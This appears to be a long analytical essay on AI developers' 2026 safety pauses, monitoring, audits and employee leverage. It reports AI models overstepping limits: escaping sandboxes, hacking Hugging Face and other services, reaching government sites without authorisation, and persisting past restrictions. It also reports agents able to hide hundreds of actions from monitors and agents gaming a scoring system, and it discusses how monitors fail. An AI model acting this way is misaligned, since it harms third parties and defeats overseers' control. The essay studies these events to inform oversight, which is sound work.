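In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment with no direct internet access and hacked Hugging Face's systems. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In a statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. Withholding that model from the public would therefore not have prevented the attack. In its later technical report, OpenAI conceded that,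 in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes its reaction to the incident. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work item by item. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared, and Rodriguez reports that this pause lasted a few weeks.

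These steps disrupted many people's work, something Shlegeris's ten employees could never have done. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of research workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI also greatly extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of its output, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

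That figure is far higher than the 3 per cent Shlegeris imagined, but the two are percentages of different totals. If the monitored activity uses a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the overhead is 2 per cent of the company's total, and if it uses half, the overhead is 10 per cent. The same measure might therefore be cheap for one company and expensive for another that monitors more of its models' activity.

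OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, although, according to Rodriguez, outside testers could not tell whether it was safe. A developer in the safety case regime would have treated that uncertainty as a reason to wait. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that an independent pilot review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Their findings concern the system around the models, so they don't settle whether Astra itself was safe to release, but they give outsiders reason not to rely on the company's own assurances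 about its monitoring.

OpenAI stopped training again that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it did so after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI later identified a more specific trigger in *Managing frontier AI risk*, according to a summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to bypass its network restrictions and gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

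During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as admitting that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Without the halt, these flaws might have remained in systems where powerful models were being trained. But OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it decided for itself when it had met that condition.

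On 28 September the company also announced that it was delaying a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI has described the same tradeoff in a model it tested internally. Previous models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Customers would pay for persistence, so the delay was probably a real sacrifice, but it was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the delay, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

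Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks over the summer and, according to Exame, temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Its largest concession came on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that it was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

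The six weeks apply to pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up half of it. A commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time and computing power on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such an obvious deception. The staff moves are harder to dismiss as part of a normal production cycle, since Anthropic took people off the teams that build its models and set no date for their return.

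| Company and month (2026) | What it gave up | For how long | What came immediately before | State at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra might be critically good at hacking | Resumed, with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A few weeks | The same | Resumed |
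| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | AI models breaching other companies during tests | Pause ended |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until its successor | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
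| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei; criticism and protests | Due to start in January, unless extended |
| Anthropic, autumn | Dozens of technical staff, with more than 100 others to follow | Indefinite | The same | Transfers under way |

The pauses give a rough estimate of the slowdown used in the model of the tradeoff. OpenAI's two-week pause and 11-day halt total 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. That figure leaves out the extra monitoring and the workloads that stayed paused for longer, but it also treats smaller-scale training as stopped when it continued in August. Anthropic's six-week pause is about 12 per cent of a year, but it stopped only one stage of the work. Both figures are well above the 1 per cent slowdown at which better techniques hardly matter in the invented example, though nobody knows whether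 the companies will accept as much in an ordinary year.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would accept stricter limits if their rivals did too. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki wanted developers to agree on levels of capability that none of them would exceed until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He didn't specify an initial limit or when it might take effect. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself, which is between about a sixth and a quarter of the delay it would accept as a common rule.

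### Why the companies accepted these costs

Incidents, worried staff, public attention and commercial interests all pushed in the same direction within five months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The order of events rules out some explanations. OpenAI's September pause began on the day its model reached the internet, so a public campaign over that escape had almost no time to cause it. But two months of criticism over Hugging Face may have made managers quicker to stop.

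Incidents seem to have been the immediate cause of OpenAI's August and September training pauses. But OpenAI missed or failed to act on the early signals before the Hugging Face incident, and made its large concessions only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems. We can't tell from this whether managers would have paused training after a clear warning that harmed nobody, such as a test in which a model planned an attack but had no way to carry it out.

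Commercial self-interest also explains some of the response. A developer whose model hacks other companies can lose customers and be sued, so OpenAI had reason to improve its security even if nobody there worried about an AI takeover. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Self-interest is a less dependable motive for guarding against a scheming model that behaves well until it can do serious damage, because such a model causes no embarrassing incidents beforehand.

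Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for safety without an incident to prompt them, since Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But the company was under other pressures. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Nolan also mentions rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic has not confirmed and which some experts dismissed as overblown.

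Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement of the delay, adding about 90 billion dollars to the value of a company worth around 1.3 trillion. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, and they may have been reacting to something else in Amodei's essay or in the market. But if shareholders do reward caution, a delay that sets back the research may cost the company less than it appears to. OpenAI, however, says that its September pause weakened its competitive position, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

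The companies also chose what to disclose. A pause makes a developer look responsible, while a request for more time that managers refused would probably stay secret. A list of announced pauses is therefore likely to make companies look more willing to pause than they are. A fair test would need a developer that had suffered no incident and faced no campaign. If incidents were the main cause in 2026, safety budgets should shrink after a year without them. If pressure from staff and the public was the main cause, budgets should last as long as the pressure does.

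### Where to place a company

To place a developer on these scales, a reader should look first at what it does before anything goes wrong. Only a fairly cautious developer will delay a model because tests are inconclusive. Stopping after a break-in is weaker evidence of caution, since even an unreasonable developer may have little choice but to stop. OpenAI's record on delaying models is mixed. It released GPT-6 Astra despite the outside testers' uncertainty but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, citing its own standards.

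The conditions for resuming work are just as informative. In Plan C, the company uses its lead to solve a problem, so it should be able to explain what it needed to learn, and someone else should be able to check whether it has learned it. A pause that ends on a fixed date, or when managers privately decide that they are confident, could last about as long and achieve far less. OpenAI published some of the flaws it found during its September pause, rather than only announcing that it was ready to continue.

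It also matters which danger a developer spends money on. Shlegeris's rushed unreasonable developer talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, least of all scheming. Such a developer could still pay for better protection against model theft. Monitoring its own models for attempts to defeat its safeguards, or permanently moving senior researchers to alignment work, is better evidence that a company is concerned about misalignment.

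The name a company gives to its procedures is a poor guide to how much safety cost it will bear. OpenAI now uses what it calls safety cases, and IT之家 reports that the company expects its stricter requirements to slow releases. To show that it belongs in Shlegeris's safety case regime, OpenAI would have to publish estimates of the chance that its models escape, both overall and if they try to, and withhold any model that exceeded a stated limit. Outsiders could easily compare those estimates with his figures of 1 and 5 per cent, but they would still have to judge whether the company had made them honestly.

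Employees can see what happens when a safety measure gets in somebody's way, which outsiders rarely can. At a rushed unreasonable developer, managers roll it back. If OpenAI's monitoring still takes up 20 per cent of the computing power it covers a year after Hugging Face, and researchers in a hurry can't get exemptions, the company has probably become permanently more willing to accept burdensome safety measures. A drop to 5 per cent would be good news if engineers had kept the same coverage.

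By these signs, OpenAI and Anthropic ended November 2026 somewhere between Plans D and C. Both had let safety work interrupt the jobs of people outside the safety teams, which is more than Shlegeris's ten employees could expect, but neither had used as much as two months of its lead on a single delay, the minimum that Greenblatt assumes for Plan C. They are also only two of the leading developers. In one version of Shlegeris's pessimistic scenario, several companies are about equally advanced and some of them are careless, so other companies would still need cheap measures even if OpenAI and Anthropic were careful.

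A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested why Anthropic might stop at this point on the scale. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the risk would double from 20 to 40 per cent. A rushed reasonable developer thinks this way, but the argument is also convenient for any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals. Anthropic's decision in January will be a useful test. If it extends the delay because its models have not met the new standard, even as a competitor releases a better model, it will be acting much more like the company in Plan C.

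## What cheap measures inside a company can achieve

A company that halts training for 11 days has gone well beyond cheap measures. The company in *Ten people on the inside* would never do that, nor would it postpone a launch because its ten concerned employees asked. But Shlegeris imagines that, like many start-ups, it lets people work on whatever they think needs doing. The ten can therefore do quite a lot, as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them.

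Staff can gather evidence that the company's models are dangerous, in the hope that managers will give up more for safety. They can add safeguards that make a model less likely to escape or cause another disaster. They can also do alignment research, aiming to produce a model that people can trust as far as possible to make decisions for them. Evidence may be the hardest of these to produce at a careless company. One commenter pointed out that such a company might stop its staff publishing findings that hurt its interests, or stop the research itself. The commenter thought it might also be sceptical of evidence from elsewhere, so moving the research to another organisation wouldn't necessarily help.

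### Two tests, applied to three measures

Shlegeris sets two tests for any measure the ten propose. It must use little computing power, and it must put very little burden on colleagues, because he expects the company to remove any measure that makes someone else's work harder. The ten can run a complicated system if everyone else can ignore it, but a measure that other people have to operate must be very simple. A measure can pass both tests and still achieve nothing, so anyone screening a proposal has to ask separately whether it works.

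Monitoring the company's own AI agents after the fact does well on the second test because staff investigate anything suspicious later, so nobody has to wait for approval. Computing power is the harder test, but a simple first scan can reduce the amount needed. In an assessment from September 2026, Anthropic describes searching about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached outside systems without permission. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total, which the company's model Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The oldest dated from January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, too late to prevent it.

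Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that can block a model's actions as it works reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Its new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the most serious incident, in which a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, because they misjudged whether the harm was real. This is a problem for the ten employees. Colleagues will resent a monitor that blocks harmless actions, so the company is more likely to remove the blocking monitors, even though they work better.

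Companies can also filter training data by removing certain documents before a model learns from them. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding texts about alignment research so that models would become better at helping with it. Now, he said, they would rather take those texts out. A model might learn from them to act like the malicious AI they describe, or learn in detail how developers plan to restrain it.

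Running such a filter takes little computing power compared with training a large model. But the data belong to another team, which will want to know whether leaving them out will make the model worse, so the request has to be simple, such as a list of documents to exclude. Once that team agrees, nobody has to do anything more until the next model. The benefit is more doubtful. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, point to research by their own team on why simple filters fail to improve safety at a later stage of training, when a model learns from example answers. The change of opinion that Shah describes is also a warning, because a team that had used up its goodwill three years ago to get alignment texts added would now have to ask for the opposite.

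A pre-release alignment audit is a set of tests for misaligned behaviour that a company runs before launching a model. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends about half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke it into behaving badly. If a test finds signs of misalignment, the developers look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Auditors can work on a copy of the model, so they disrupt few people's work unless they find a problem. The ten can therefore carry out an audit cheaply, but fixing a problem may mean discarding much of an expensive training run, and they can't make the company do that.

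Audits also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers who retrain a model until it passes may be selecting for a model that is good at passing. *Putting up Bumpers* says that a company with excellent versions of all the methods might repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, while an unlucky company with two or three methods could end up with a dangerous model after a handful of attempts. Anthropic's audits found early versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on programming tasks, and the company partly corrected this. But its audits gave no warning of misalignment as serious as it later found in the 2026 incidents. It had never tested a model on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the situation was real. It has since added one, which will help with that particular problem.

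### How much the ten would have to work with

Shah also thought 0.3 per cent of the company's computing power was a more realistic share for the ten staff than Shlegeris's 3 per cent. The ten make up 1 per cent of the staff, but he chose a lower figure partly because safety teams do not use much computing power.

The table shows roughly how much of the company's AI activity, measured by computing power, the ten could monitor if they did nothing else. One column uses the 20 per cent overhead that OpenAI estimated for its own monitoring, and the other uses an invented figure of 2 per cent.

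| The team's share of computing power | Activity covered by a monitor with a 20% overhead | Activity covered by a monitor with a 2% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | All of it, with computing power to spare |
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 15% |

Even at Shlegeris's figure, a team using the expensive monitor would leave most activity unwatched and would have to choose the most dangerous part to monitor. For a team with a 0.3 per cent share, making the monitor ten times cheaper achieves as much as raising that share to 3 per cent, and outsiders can make the monitor cheaper for the team.

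Shah's bigger objection is that almost any useful measure disrupts other people's work, because a large company's systems are complex and the people who build them work under many constraints. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers treat a system that only just works as finished and move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it.

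The replies narrowed the disagreement but didn't settle it. One was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mainly deal with models the company uses internally. There was also a concession that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are rare among safety researchers. Shah thought the exception he allowed, after-the-fact monitoring, would be easier to introduce if the team combined it with analyses the company wanted anyway. Someone else suggested safety measures that improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

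Shah's team has since had some success in getting safety work into Google's products and internal systems. It worked with the company's security teams to build monitoring into AI agents that Google uses internally. It also helped to introduce probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, as a defence against misuse. Shah and Farquhar describe adding probes as quite a complex change because it affects many parts of Google's systems, and they say work on such measures started well before anyone needed them because of the company's safety framework. This fits Shah's objection rather well, since probes usually take little computing power to run, yet installing them took the cooperation of many people at a company that had already decided to take severe risks seriously. In a December 2025 interview with Shah, Wiblin summarised Shah's view as being that carrying out safety work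 within a company's competing constraints is harder than working out what to do.

An indifferent company could obstruct the ten in other ways, even without meaning to. It might keep information within separate teams, so that the ten would have to persuade each team to audit its own risky work. Shah thinks information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless somebody works to prevent that. Managers might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and so stop hiring them. Most seriously, AI might automate so much of the research that a handful of trusted staff could build the most powerful system in secret. The ten might then have excellent monitoring of the company's other models but none of that system.

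### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in May 2024 that both had resigned. Leike said that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left, including two Superalignment researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for alleged leaks.

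The promise may also have been smaller than it sounded. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay recalled that it covered only OpenAI's computing power to date. If so, it was a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later. The commenter thought 3 per cent of a leading company's computing power was probably more than the whole promise, and doubted that a careless company would give that much to people working on something it didn't care about.

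The Superalignment team could not get what it needed even though it had a public promise and the support of the company's chief scientist. The ten would have neither, and Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company that wants to get out of a commitment will be able to. They might therefore do better to rely on work that needs no special allocation of resources.

### What alignment research can do on a small budget

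An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of what a small budget can achieve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

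For each kind of failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. They could see one another's results, and they worked for up to 48 hours or until their results stopped improving. The researchers tested each method on three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. They combined these figures using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's score on just one benchmark. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark data.

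According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to devise methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 in total. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the average human idea closed 20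 per cent. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

For the ten, the cost matters more than who won. An agent costs about 4 dollars an hour to run, so five agents cost about 960 dollars for the full 48 hours. One human researcher costs 1,200 dollars for eight hours at the study's rate of 150 dollars an hour. A hundred and fifty half-hour training runs add 75 hours on one processor. Even a team with 0.3 per cent of a large company's computing power could do that many times over.

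Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents much either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the two groups performed similarly. If that holds more widely, safety researchers should spend less time proposing fixes for known problems and more time building tests for problems that nobody can yet measure.

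The method is less certain to work on the models that matter most. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic released had closed 72 per cent. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic's other audits had missed the behaviour behind its security incidents.

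Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. But the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. The study also covers only failures that already have a test. If a scheming model behaves well whenever it might be under examination, the agents have no measured failure to work on.

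### Getting research into another company

Shlegeris expects that during the dangerous period, far more people will be worried about catastrophe outside a careless company than inside it. Those outside can help the ten inside by doing exportable research. The ten can't use a method that runs only on its inventor's internal software or needs a large team to operate.

How people should use such research depends on who is ahead. If one careless company has a clear lead, its models are likely to pose the greatest danger. Shlegeris suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own models. If several careless companies are level, any of them could cause a catastrophe. Concerned employees at each should then concentrate on getting measures such as monitoring installed at their own company, since only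 insiders can do that, and leave research that any company could use to people elsewhere.

Some safety tools developed at one company have been adopted by another. Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind built its auditing system, Gram, on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that simulates situations in which a model might misbehave. The team adapted it to focus on sabotage and made the simulated situations more realistic. This is good evidence that a competitor will use outside safety research, though it may depend on having a large safety team to adapt the tool, as Google DeepMind does. Shah and Farquhar also say that automated auditing is very practical to work on, but that it is unclear whether it matters for the risk of human extinction.

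An idea can spread too. Two years ago, many people dismissed a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, as too unreliable to be worth monitoring. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind, argued that it was worth preserving, and Shah and Farquhar believe this led to a tentative agreement across the industry. They are judging their own influence, and the agreement may not last once a model with less readable reasoning turns out to be much more capable.

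Researchers connected with Anthropic have also released tools that correct bad behaviour. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) published an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with very little human work, and Anthropic has made the system from the August study available to other developers. A careless company could try either cheaply, but that depends on someone inside wanting to, which is one reason Shlegeris thinks ten concerned employees are much better than none.

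### Whether better hackers will defeat cheap safeguards

The commenter's worry about AI systems attacking their monitors was reasonable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI's test networks were easier targets than real ones, so the result alone doesn't show that a model could defeat a leading developer's defences. But in September, OpenAI's agents escaped from its research environments when the company told them to try, and outside reviewers found that agents could have kept hundreds of actions from being monitored.

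This affects monitoring most, because a monitor is a program on the company's computers and gives no protection if a model can take control of those computers. A cheap monitor may therefore depend on expensive security that somebody else has to pay for. OpenAI repaired its environments during a halt in training that the ten could never have arranged. Data filtering and alignment training are less affected, since they are meant to change what the model tries to do, but it is harder to tell whether they have worked.

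However, Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models got out through a configuration mistake, and checking for such mistakes is dull, inexpensive work that a small team can do. Shah and Farquhar also argue that present models need to reason in readable text to carry out difficult tasks. An attack that could defeat good defences would probably be difficult enough to leave a readable record of the model's reasoning. Shah and Farquhar are nevertheless preparing for models whose reasoning people can't follow.

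*Putting up Bumpers* limits its claims to early systems with roughly human abilities. It expects existing alignment methods to work less well once models reason much better than people, and it expects those models to get past audits in ways no human tester would have thought of. The hope is that earlier AI systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. If they are, cheap safeguards need to work only for a limited time. If the company instead uses those systems to build more capable models as fast as it can, the safeguards will fail with nothing ready to replace them.

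### Signs that an inside team is achieving something

An employee can judge whether her team matters by looking at what happened the last time an audit failed or a monitor raised a serious alarm. The team's work changed the risk only if somebody acted on the finding, for example by retraining the model, repairing the training task or taking away an agent's access. If a team's audits never fail, its models may be safe or its tests may be too easy. To find out, colleagues can deliberately build a misaligned model and see whether the audits catch it. *Putting up Bumpers* recommends such exercises, but warns that success gives only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many ways.

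She should also find out which models her team can see. Monitoring the public chatbot will achieve little if the strongest models are used elsewhere in the company, and a team that first hears of a new model in the launch announcement can't audit it before launch. She should count the computing power the team actually receives, not the amount managers have announced.

Publications are a poorer guide, since a company can praise a paper without using it. Shah and Farquhar's team used to avoid working on the immediate problems of Google's Gemini models, but now puts more emphasis on getting its methods into them. It also moved most of its work on understanding models' internal workings away from one prominent technique after mainly negative results, which a team that exists for show would have little reason to report.

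People outside the company can see very little of this. Shah would like third-party evaluators to have enough access to study a company's practices in detail and publish what they find, with sensitive parts removed. Failing that, he recommends scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which one person compiles by reading the companies' safety documents. Readers can learn from such a scorecard that a company has published no audit, but often not whether a company that did publish one has ignored the result.

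## What employees can win by pressing for costly changes

An employee who finds that her company has ignored an audit can threaten to leave, which no outside reader of its safety documents can do. In the bargain that Redwood Research describes, the company then accepts changes she chooses, up to a fixed cost, and she is well placed to check that it makes them. That limit can't be much higher than what losing her would cost. Managers may also avoid a decision before anyone objects if they know that valuable staff would resign over it.

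### What a threat to leave is worth

Resignations are a greater threat to AI companies than to most employers. Brookings attributes this to supply and demand, and describes the risk of losing staff as potentially fatal for an AI company.

If a group's departure would set the company back *L* days, and managers see a probability *p* that the group will leave, they should concede roughly *p* × *L* days at most. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing one researcher sets the company back a day, while losing 50 at once sets it back 60 days because whole projects stop. One researcher who is certain to resign can win a day's worth of changes, which might be enough for a small monitoring project but not for a delayed launch. If managers see a 50 per cent chance that all 50 will leave, they should accept a delay of up to 30 days. Real companies may concede less, because granting one request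 invites another.

A larger group has more influence only if its members want the same thing. If ten of the 50 want a delay, ten want more computing power for safety research and the rest want an end to military contracts, the company can grant the smallest demand and leave the other employees to decide whether to continue without those it has satisfied. A safety researcher can try to direct her less informed colleagues' anger at the decisions that matter most, but Shlegeris expects this to be clumsy in practice.

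Safety researchers are weak bargainers in one respect, because a company can keep training models without them. One safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubts that even losing every alignment researcher would be catastrophic for the companies' claim to be doing alignment work. Many other engineers work on getting models to do what people want, most of them would not quit, and policymakers could easily mistake their work for alignment research. Companies would be hurt most by losing the people who make the models more capable, so a safety team that wants a costly concession needs those people's support.

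AI may also make researchers easier to replace. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that the field has roughly a year to build safety into the industry before stock-market listings and competition make that impossible. A commenter there called the idea that safety researchers already have no leverage "really, really false". Both views can be right if researchers have leverage now but will have less as AI systems take over more of the research. Staff who plan to make a large demand would then have reason to make it early.

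Money and secrecy also weaken the threat to resign. Companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only if they stay until a set date, so quitting can mean giving up a lot of money. Confidentiality rules stop an employee from telling outsiders exactly what alarmed her. A commenter under *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that unions in other industries have negotiated solutions to many of these problems, including protection against dismissal without just cause, shares that keep vesting during a strike, and strike funds. The commenter added that Google DeepMind's London staff had already held a union drive over military contracts and had begun to consider "research strikes". Employees can threaten a strike more credibly than a resignation because strikers hope to keep their jobs.

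### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

Employees have won one very large concession from a leading developer, the reinstatement of its chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Transformer cites later reporting that the board acted because it believed he had misled its members, for example by making one think that another wanted a third removed. About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within a week. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving.

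The employees met almost every condition for a strong bargaining position, since nearly all of them took part, they agreed on one demand, and they had other jobs to go to. But the directors they defeated had been trying to hold management to account, which was the board's job. Transformer noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, all known for their concern about safety, appeared not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. By mid-May 2024, none of the four worked at OpenAI.

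The signatories didn't necessarily oppose caution. Many may have wanted to save the company, or their shares in it, from a decision that the board had barely explained. But the episode shows that a workforce acting together pushes for whatever most of its members want. A minority worried about misalignment benefits from this collective power only after persuading a great many colleagues, and until then the power may be used against it.

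### What the resignations of 2024 won

Leike and the others who left OpenAI in 2024 had no such numbers. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and he gave up shares so that he could criticise it. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. After the press exposed these terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from their promises. This was a gain for everyone who left later, because they could speak out with less financial risk, but it cost OpenAI hardly any money and did not slow its work.

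OpenAI's other response was to create a Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its own board members. VentureBeat described the move as an attempt to meet the concerns "on its own terms". OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model, so the departures had evidently not persuaded it to wait.

In June, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling for protection for staff who speak publicly about risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee. Both were ways to raise concerns with the company, whereas staff had asked for the freedom to warn outsiders.

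The people who resigned had used up their bargaining power. A company has no reason to make concessions to someone who has left and isn't offering to come back. It may still worry that others will follow, but in 2024 OpenAI was apparently willing to accept that risk.

### Letters and warnings in 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had far more support. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), 394 OpenAI employees signed it. So did people whom staff would normally be bargaining against, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

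Executives could sign because the statement was addressed to the US government and required nothing of their companies. Nobody threatened to leave if the government refused. The Google DeepMind researcher who doubted the effect of mass resignations had also said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies publicly called for all AI companies, including their own, to shut down. The 1,171 signatures don't prove him wrong, because the statement was much milder. But they let worried staff see how many colleagues shared at least some of their concern, and staff need to know that before they can make a joint threat.

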